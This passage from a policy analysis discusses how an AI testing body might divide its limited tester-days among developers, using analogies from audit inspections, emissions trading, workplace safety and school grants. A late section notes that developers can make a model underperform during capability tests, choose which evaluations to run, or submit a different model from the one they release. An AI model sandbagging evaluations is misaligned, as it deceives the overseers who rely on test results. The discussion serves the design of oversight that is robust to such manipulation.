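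The researchers compared similar firms, as well as firms that had moved from the three-year schedule to the annual one. This is better than a plain comparison, but a firm that passes 100 clients is usually growing, and may be hiring better staff and improving its procedures at the same time. Statistical matching cannot remove every difference of this kind. If the effect is real, it is encouraging for AI testing because it would mean that more frequent inspection changes behaviour, although doubling the inspection rate in Gujarat hardly changed it.

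Fixed frequencies can also bunch inspections together. Hundreds of small audit firms registered in the PCAOB's first two years, so their three-year deadlines would have fallen together. In the PCAOB's *Retention of Rule 4003(d) Relating to Inspection Frequency*, a board member warned of peaks and valleys in the workload every three years for the rest of the Board's existence. The Board gave itself the power to shift the dates. A small testing body would soon have the same problem if several developers released models in the same month.

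A deadline also has little effect if inspectors can't get access. The PCAOB was due to inspect 49 foreign firms for the first time by the end of 2009, in 24 jurisdictions where it had never inspected before, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission notice (SEC, 2010). The law required inspections at a set frequency, but it could not compel foreign governments to let the inspectors in.

A rule change described by the SEC (2016) also ended the Board's three-year inspection cycle for firms that do a substantial part of an audit but never sign an audit report themselves. According to a related SEC document, the Board undertook to inspect at least 5% of these firms each year. At that minimum, the average firm can expect an inspection every 20 years. But if firms can't predict which of them the Board will pick, each still has some reason to be careful every year, even with far fewer inspections.

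### Stricter measurement for larger emitters

The EU's emissions trading system requires the largest polluters to measure their emissions more accurately, whereas the rules described so far treat the quality of the data as fixed. Companies in the system have to hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so a plant that understates its emissions saves money.

The EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation divides plants by annual emissions into category A (up to 50,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent), category B (more than 50,000 and up to 500,000) and category C (more than 500,000). It also defines four tiers of accuracy for measuring the amount of fuel burned.

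| Tier | Largest permitted uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% |

Plants in categories B and C generally have to meet the highest tier, while those in category A may use lower ones. An operator can ask for an exception if the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. A category C plant may then drop one tier, and plants in the other categories may drop two.

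The reason is that the same percentage uncertainty amounts to more tonnes at a larger plant. An uncertainty of 5% is 2,500 tonnes at a plant that emits 50,000 tonnes, but 50,000 tonnes at a plant that emits 1 million. Reducing the larger plant's uncertainty to 1.5% lowers it to 15,000 tonnes.

The European Commission's guidelines for AI instead allow every provider the same 30% margin. The delay model's calculations support the emissions approach. If harm grows with the square of compute and the testing body uses the proportional rule, a 30% understatement raises the total loss by 3.2% when A makes it but by only 0.6% when E does. A stricter standard for E would waste effort. Large developers can also better afford careful measurement, and they already keep detailed logs of expensive training runs.

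The measurements are easier to check in emissions trading because a plant's fuel bills and meters exist independently of its emissions report. The system also requires an accredited outside verifier, but the company hires and pays the verifier, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. Accreditation may prevent the worst false reporting. A strict tier limits only honest error, and a company that forges its fuel records can still appear to meet it.

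### Choosing workplaces to inspect

The best evidence on whether a different targeting rule would have prevented more harm comes from Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel's 2023 study of inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA listed dangerous workplaces using injury rates that employers had reported, and when it couldn't visit all of them, it chose at random which to inspect. This let the researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA didn't inspect.

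Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the following five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA would have prevented more than twice as many injuries if it had inspected those workplaces. A much simpler rule, inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, would have prevented nearly as many.

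This is encouraging for a testing body that wants to allocate its effort by compute. The simple rule is based only on how much harm is likely at each place, and leaving out how well an inspection works there made the results only slightly worse. A testing body knows almost nothing about which developers would respond best to testing, but a decent guess about where the harm would be greatest may be enough.

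OSHA had years of injury records from thousands of workplaces and could check its predictions against later injuries. Testers of AI models have no such record of harm and can only guess from compute what one would look like. The randomised comparison supports the figure of 2.4 injuries, but the gains from better targeting are predictions about a policy OSHA never carried out. They assume that employers would have reported injuries just as honestly under that policy, when an employer might report fewer if it knew that a high count would bring an inspector.

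### Who resists a correction

Better data can fail to change how money is allocated if those who would lose from it can block the change. Until the late 1990s, Title I used the latest ten-year census, whose figures could be more than a decade old before they were replaced. Congress ordered a switch to more recent estimates in 1994, but by the end of 1997 it had blocked every shift of money that would have followed, according to Education Week (1997). Iowa stood to lose more than most states. Its senator Tom Harkin sat on the committee that wrote the spending bill, which guaranteed that no state would lose money because of the new figures.

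Congress repeated the guarantee for the 1999–2000 school year (Education Week, 1999). According to Zaslavsky and Schirm, a full guarantee with a flat budget can freeze the allocation almost completely, regardless of new data. *Title I Funding* (2002), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that grants did not fully adjust when poor children moved, and that looser guarantees could shift money towards poorer districts.

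Under WIC, the nutrition programme for mothers and young children, each state keeps last year's grant if the budget allows, and part of any increase in funding goes to the states furthest below their fair share. A testing body with a fixed number of tester-days has no increase to distribute, so it can raise one developer's share only by cutting another's.

In AI testing, the resistance would come from developers whose share of testing was about to rise, and they would be few and very influential. The nuclear template provides for this sort of complaint by giving a state the right to consultations, but not a veto, if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular plants.

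Pressure can also change the inspections without changing the formula. The PCAOB's annual and three-year schedules did not change in its 2026 procedures, but the SEC (2026) cut the Board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the SEC's chairman warned of excessive burdens on business. In April the Board asked for comments on possible changes to its inspections (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). Vien reported in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that by November the Board's new chairman planned to examine fewer individual audits and pay more attention to firms' own quality-control systems.

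The CLS Blue Sky Blog article asks whether the SEC or the new Board is trying to dilute the findings on the largest and most politically influential firms. Better results could also mean that the audits have improved. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the number of inspections is public but their depth is not. A testing body that published only its tester-days would leave the same uncertainty.

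Nuclear safeguards records are also limited as evidence because states have rarely diverted declared material, and nobody can tell how much of that is due to inspections, let alone to the square-root formula. For school grants and workplace inspections, researchers can at least use poverty counts, however noisy, and injury counts to estimate what a different formula would have done. Serious harm from frontier AI models may also be rare, in which case a testing body could use a poor formula for years without any sign that something was wrong.

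## Designing a rule that tolerates bad reports

A testing body may never find out that its formula was wrong, so it makes sense to choose one that does tolerably well under many assumptions. Most protections against bad reports make the allocation somewhat worse when the reports are true. The figures below illustrate this with the five invented developers and, except where noted, the delay model.

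### Minimax regret

Robust optimisation is a set of methods for making decisions when some inputs are uncertain and nobody can put probabilities on them. The simplest version picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is often too cautious. Minimax regret instead picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an outcome and the best that someone who knew the truth could have achieved. Excess loss is a measure of regret, so minimax regret fits the testing problem well.

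*Robust Sampling Budget Allocation Under Deep Uncertainty*, by Perry, Xu and colleagues, applies minimax regret to a similar problem. An engineer has to pick the best of six designs, can run 100 simulations, and knows each design's average performance and variability only as ranges. If the engineer treats the midpoint of every range as the true value, the designs get 39, 28, 16, 8, 5 and 3 simulations. Minimax regret divides the simulations more evenly, giving the designs 25, 22, 18, 17, 11 and 8.

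Perry and colleagues drew 4,000 possible sets of true values from the ranges and measured how much each division reduced the chance of picking the best design. In 99.9% of draws, the reduction was at most 8 percentage points with minimax regret, 15 with equal shares and 16 with the midpoints. When the designs were nearly indistinguishable, equal shares did as well as minimax regret. With 24 designs, minimax regret did best in only two of four cases, because the approximation used to solve the problem became less accurate. A body with five developers can calculate the answer directly, without that approximation. These results support the method but don't establish which exponent to use, because the engineer's goal is to find the best design rather than to prevent harm.

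### A compromise exponent

Suppose the testing body doesn't know whether b is 1 or 2. The best exponent is either 0.5 or 1, and picking the wrong one wastes 15.4% or 13.2% even if every report is accurate. With an exponent of 0.75, the excess loss is 3.7% if b = 1 and 3.2% if b = 2. The minimax choice is 0.74, which loses 3.4% in both cases.

Survey designers make a similar compromise when they want good estimates for small areas as well as large ones. Molefe and Clark's *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* builds on an approach that weights each area by its population raised to a power q between 0 and 2. Molefe and Clark recommend simply making sample sizes proportional to population raised to the power q/2. This rule has the same form as the delay model's, a = b/2.

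The compromise depends on which possibilities the body takes seriously:

| What the body is unsure about | Best exponent | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether b is 1 or 2 | 0.74 | 3.4% |
| Where b lies between 0 and 2 | 0.48 | 14% |
| Whether b is 1 or 2, and whether the delay or the deadline model is right | 0.9 | 11% |
| Whether b is 1 or 2, and whether A reports all its compute or only a third | 1.2 | 32% |

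An exponent near 0.75 is therefore a good choice only if the body is fairly sure of the delay model and of a narrow range for b. If extra testing remains useful for longer than the delay model assumes, as the detection scores of Goyal and colleagues suggest, the compromise exponent between b = 1 and b = 2 is above 1.

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each possibility is. A body that thinks b = 2 is four times as likely as b = 1 would get the lowest average loss with an exponent of about 0.9. Minimizing average loss may be better if the body has real evidence about b, but at present it would mostly be guessing at the probabilities too.

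Changing the exponent gives little protection against a large lie, as the last row of the table shows. If b = 2 and A reports a third of its compute, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1.2 only lowers the excess loss from 43% to 31%. It seems best to choose the exponent to suit the uncertainty about b and to deal with false reports in other ways.

### Ranges instead of single figures

One way to tolerate bad reports is to allocate days using a range of possible compute figures. Suppose A reports 16.7 units, but outside estimates allow anything up to 50, and the body is sure of the other four figures. If b = 2, A should get 250 days if the report is true and 500 if the true figure is 50. The minimax choice, which minimizes the largest possible excess loss, is the midpoint of 375 days, with an excess loss of 6.7% at either end of the range. Believing the report could lead to an excess loss of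 33%, and assuming a figure of 50 could lead to one of 25%. If b = 1, the midpoint is 284 days and the largest excess loss is 1.5%, compared with 6.9% if the body believes a false report.

If A's report is true, however, the body spends 125 too many days on A when b = 2, and the other four developers lose those days. The method also helps only when the ranges differ between developers. Stretching every range upwards by the same factor would cancel out under a power rule, as shared errors do.

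The method rewards good documentation when a developer wants less testing, because the developer could narrow its range by opening its records. A developer that wants more testing might keep its records vague to widen its range. The body could counter this by using the lower end of the range for any developer that gains from a high figure, if it can identify those developers.

### Averages with outside estimates and past reports

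A simpler alternative is to take the geometric mean of the report and an outside estimate. If b = 2, A reports a third of its compute and the outside estimate is exactly right, this cuts the excess loss under the proportional rule from 33% to 7.7%. But if A is honest and the outside estimate is too low by a factor of three, using the geometric mean causes a 7.7% excess loss, while using the report alone would cause none.

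Averaging a developer's report with an outside estimate does little to correct honest mistakes, because outside estimates are much less precise than honest reports. If an honest report is typically off by 15%, and an outside estimate is within a factor of three nine times out of ten, weighting each figure by its precision would give the report about 95% of the weight. The body could therefore accept the report unless the two figures differ by more than a factor of, say, three. In that case, it could use their average until someone has checked the figures.

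Averaging a developer's reports over three years delays the full effect of a lie. If A truthfully reports 50 units for two years and then starts reporting 16.7, the average falls to 38.9 in the first year of lying, 27.8 in the second and 16.7 in the third. With b = 2 and the proportional rule, the excess loss is 1.6%, 8.9% and 33% in those years. This gives the body a year or two to discover the lie, but, as with school grants, the average also lags behind real growth.

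### Slopes, bands and caps

Under the earlier threshold rule, C lost all of its 333 days if it reported 30% too little. Increasing the weight gradually reduces this loss. Suppose the body gives developers no weight below 8 units, full weight above 16, and weight that rises linearly in between. With accurate reports, A and B get 320 days each, C gets 280 and D gets 80. If C reports 30% too little, it still gets 122 days, and a 1% understatement reduces its allocation by only about four days. However, every small error by C or D now changes the division.

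If the body groups reports into bands, small errors change the allocation only when a report is near the edge of its band. The bands could be 4 to 8 units, 8 to 16, 16 to 32 and 32 to 64, with each developer getting twice as many days as one in the band below. A would get 471 days, B 235, C and D 118 each, and E 59. If b = 2 and all reports are accurate, such coarse bands lose only 2%. C could understate its compute by 30% without changing the allocation. But B is close to the bottom of its band, and if it understated its compute by just over 20%, it would drop to 133 days. The European Commission's margin would allow an error that large, so bands need a rule for reports near the edges, such as asking for better records.

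If the body uses the proportional rule but caps each developer at 350 days, A could underreport its compute by up to 46% without changing how much testing it gets. Moderate lies by A would then hurt no one and gain A nothing. If b = 2, though, the cap causes an excess loss of 9.9% every year, even when A is honest. If b = 1, the cap cuts the excess loss from 15.4% to 4.0%.

### Floors

A floor protects against the opposite danger, that a developer reports almost no compute and so gets almost no testing. The table shows the excess loss, in per cent, for three ways of dividing the 1,000 days. The second and third give every developer 50 days, then divide the remaining 750 by the rule.

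| Rule | All accurate, b = 1 | All accurate, b = 2 | A at a third, b = 1 | A at a third, b = 2 | E at a tenth, b = 1 | E at a tenth, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.75, no floors | 3.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 37.2 | 64.5 | 11.4 |
| Floors, then exponent 0.75 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 42.3 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Floors, then proportional | 3.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 38.6 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Without a floor, E could reduce its testing to 14 days by reporting a tenth of its compute. If b = 1, that would do more damage than A misreporting its compute by a factor of three, because problems at E would stay hidden for a very long time. The floor prevents most of this damage.

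Floors also make the shares more equal, as a lower exponent does. Adding them to the 0.75 rule therefore evens out the shares twice, which works very well if b = 1 and badly if b = 2. Setting floors and dividing the rest proportionally does about as well as the 0.75 rule when reports are accurate, and much better when E reports almost nothing. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* warns that the results of such compromises vary with the parameter chosen, so the body should calculate the floor size and the exponent together.

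Floors take up more of the budget as the number of developers grows. With five developers they take a quarter of it, but with 15 developers floors at the same level would take three-quarters, much of it perhaps for companies whose models can't do serious harm. The body would then need a minimum size for entry, which would bring back a threshold.

### A random component

The body could also distribute some days by lottery, so that no developer could count on light testing. Suppose it divides 900 days in proportion to compute and gives the remaining 100 to one developer drawn at random. If b = 2 and reports are accurate, the average excess loss is 4.1%. If the body instead divided those 100 days equally, the excess loss would be only 0.6%, because large blocks of testing have diminishing returns.

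Randomness has less of a downside within a developer, where it changes what testers examine but not how many days they spend. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors use their own judgment to choose most of a fixed number of audits, but pick some at random or spread them across the company's units. Auditors are not allowed to cancel a randomly chosen audit because it looks unimportant. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding rarer failures takes many more audits, so Bodkin and colleagues rely more on warning signs to detect those problems early.

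### What verification is worth

If A reports a third of its compute, b = 1 and the body uses the square-root rule, correcting the report is worth up to 65 tester-days. With the true figure, 935 days of testing would do as much good as 1,000 days with the false one. With b = 2 and the proportional rule, the correction is worth 250 days. If A's report is only 30% too low, the values fall to 7 and 31 days.

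Checks use up days that could have gone to testing. At ten days per developer, checking all five leaves 950 days for testing and raises the loss by 5.3%. If a threefold lie by A is the only danger and a check always catches it, checking all five is worthwhile only if the chance of that lie is above 76% with b = 1, or above 16% with b = 2. Checking A alone raises the loss by only 1%, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 15% with b = 1, or above 3% with b = 2. If a check catches the lie only half the time, these thresholds double, so checking all five is never worthwhile with b = 1.

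These calculations leave out deterrence, which may be the main benefit. If checks deter A from misreporting, the body gains the full value of a correct report without catching anyone.

Concentrating on the largest developer isn't always best either. Under the 0.75 rule with b = 1, a threefold understatement by B causes a 16% loss, compared with 6% for the same lie by A, because A's lie partly corrects the division while B's makes it worse. With b = 2, A's lie does more harm, causing a 37% loss compared with 12% for B's.

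Stricter accuracy requirements for large developers, like those in European emissions trading, reduce honest errors without using many of the body's days. With b = 2 and the proportional rule, errors within the Commission's 30% margin could cause a loss of up to 9.9%. If A alone had to be accurate within 10%, the worst case would fall to 5.9%. Tightening the margin for only the other four instead would lower it to 5.2%, so improving one large developer's records does almost as much as improving those of four smaller ones. Erben and colleagues also recommend that regulators demand documentation in proportion to their need to verify. A would bear most of the burden, and might object that its competitors were allowed to report less accurately.

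### A full design

One budget can combine several of these protections. Suppose the body spends 50 days on checks, gives each developer a minimum of 50 days, allocates 600 days using the 0.75 rule and holds 100 in reserve. It then allocates the reserve by the same rule if the checks confirm the reports, or gives all of it to A if they show that A reported only a third of its compute.

If the reports are honest, A gets 343 days, B 198, C 169, D 138 and E 102. If the checks catch the lie, A gets 294, B 215, C 183, D 148 and E 108. Compared with the best use of all 1,000 days, the excess loss is 5.5% (b = 1) or 16% (b = 2) with honest reports, and 5.7% (b = 1) or 25% (b = 2) when the lie is caught. Under the plain 0.75 rule without checks, it is 3.7% (b = 1) or 3.2% (b = 2) with honest reports, and 6.2% (b = 1) or 37% (b = 2) with the lie. The protection therefore increases the loss whenever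 the reports are true, by almost 13 percentage points if b = 2.

The floors cause more than half of that cost at b = 2, for the reason described above. The reserve is also too small to undo the lie. If testing starts before the checks are finished, the part of the rule's days that the body must hold back to undo a false report completely is

s × (1 − e^a)

where s is the share the developer should get under the rule and e is its reporting error. For a threefold understatement by A under the proportional rule, this is 0.5 × (1 − 1/3), or a third. A better design keeps the checks and the floors, divides the other 700 days in proportion to compute, and holds back 233 of them until the checks are done. The table gives the excess losses in per cent for all three designs.

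| Design | Honest, b = 1 | Honest, b = 2 | Lie caught, b = 1 | Lie caught, b = 2 | Lie missed, b = 1 | Lie missed, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 rule, no checks | 3.7 | 3.2 | – | – | 6.2 | 37.2 |
| Floors, 0.75 rule, reserve of 100 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 12.5 | 50.1 |
| Floors, proportional rule, reserve of 233 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 46.2 |

With the larger reserve, the result is the same whether A was honest or the body caught its lie. If b = 2 and the checks always catch a threefold lie by A, this design has a lower average loss than the plain rule when the chance of that lie is above about 18%. If b = 1, it does worse than the plain rule even when the checks catch the lie, and only deterrence or the danger of near-zero reports could justify it. Both protected designs do worst when the checks miss the lie, because the body has then spent resources on checks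 and still misdirected its testing.

A body that can finish its checks before testing begins doesn't need a reserve, because it can correct the report. In practice the figures may arrive in stages. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before training, again with more detail when training is complete, and once more when the model is final. The body could allocate the first testing days using the forecast made before training, and the reserve using the figure reported once training is complete. The table omits one drawback of holding days back, which is that problems found late in the year have had longer to do harm. Developers also have to prepare without knowing how many testers will come.

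### Using test results to divide the rest

The body could also assign the reserve based on what testers find. A first round of testing would give it some information about each model's abilities, which are more closely related to risk than training compute is. Heim and Koessler rate the correlation with risk as medium for training compute and medium to high for capability evaluations. They propose compute as a first filter, and the body could apply that idea by dividing the first round by compute, then sending more testers wherever a model showed signs of a dangerous ability.

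However, capability results are easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler rate the difficulty of circumventing them as low to medium, compared with high for compute. A developer can make its model underperform during tests without making it less capable. It could also choose which evaluations to run or, as Erben and colleagues point out, submit a different model from the one it releases. They suggest that a varied set of benchmarks could reduce some of the problems. A body that cut testing after reassuring results would reward such manipulation, just as the power rule rewards low compute reports.

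Even honest first-round results can mislead, because a short round often misses real problems. If 5% of a developer's work has a certain problem, ten random checks will miss it 60% of the time. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) examines a similar failure in two-stage experiments, where researchers put estimates from a small first stage into Neyman's formula. If one group happens to show no variation in the first stage, the formula allocates none of the second-stage sample to it. With yes-or-no outcomes, this can happen by chance after a first stage of any finite size.

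*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* shows that the regret from splitting equally has an upper limit, while the regret from following estimates from a small pilot does not. Equal shares are better by this standard, though the paper describes the standard as very conservative. This suggests that a testing body should use first-round results only to allocate the reserve. The floors and the first-round days then protect a developer's share from a run of lucky results.

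Other indicators have similar weaknesses. Incident counts measure actual harm, but only after it has happened, and they depend on companies reporting it. The number of users is related to accidents and misuse, but is a poor guide to the risk from a model that a company uses only internally or that someone steals before release. Experts can estimate risk directly, but Heim and Koessler consider such estimates still highly immature, because there is little historical data and experts can easily overlook important scenarios. Unless the developer controls all the indicators, combining several weakens the effect of a lie about any one of them, as averaging with an outside estimate does.

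Another possible signal, which Erben and colleagues mention, is how well a developer understands its own model. The regulator would ask the developer to predict the results of later tests from earlier ones, and could impose further requirements if the predictions were poor. A testing body could assign part of its reserve to the developers that predicted worst. A developer could try to game this by making its model perform as predicted, but it would have to do so on tests it hadn't yet seen.
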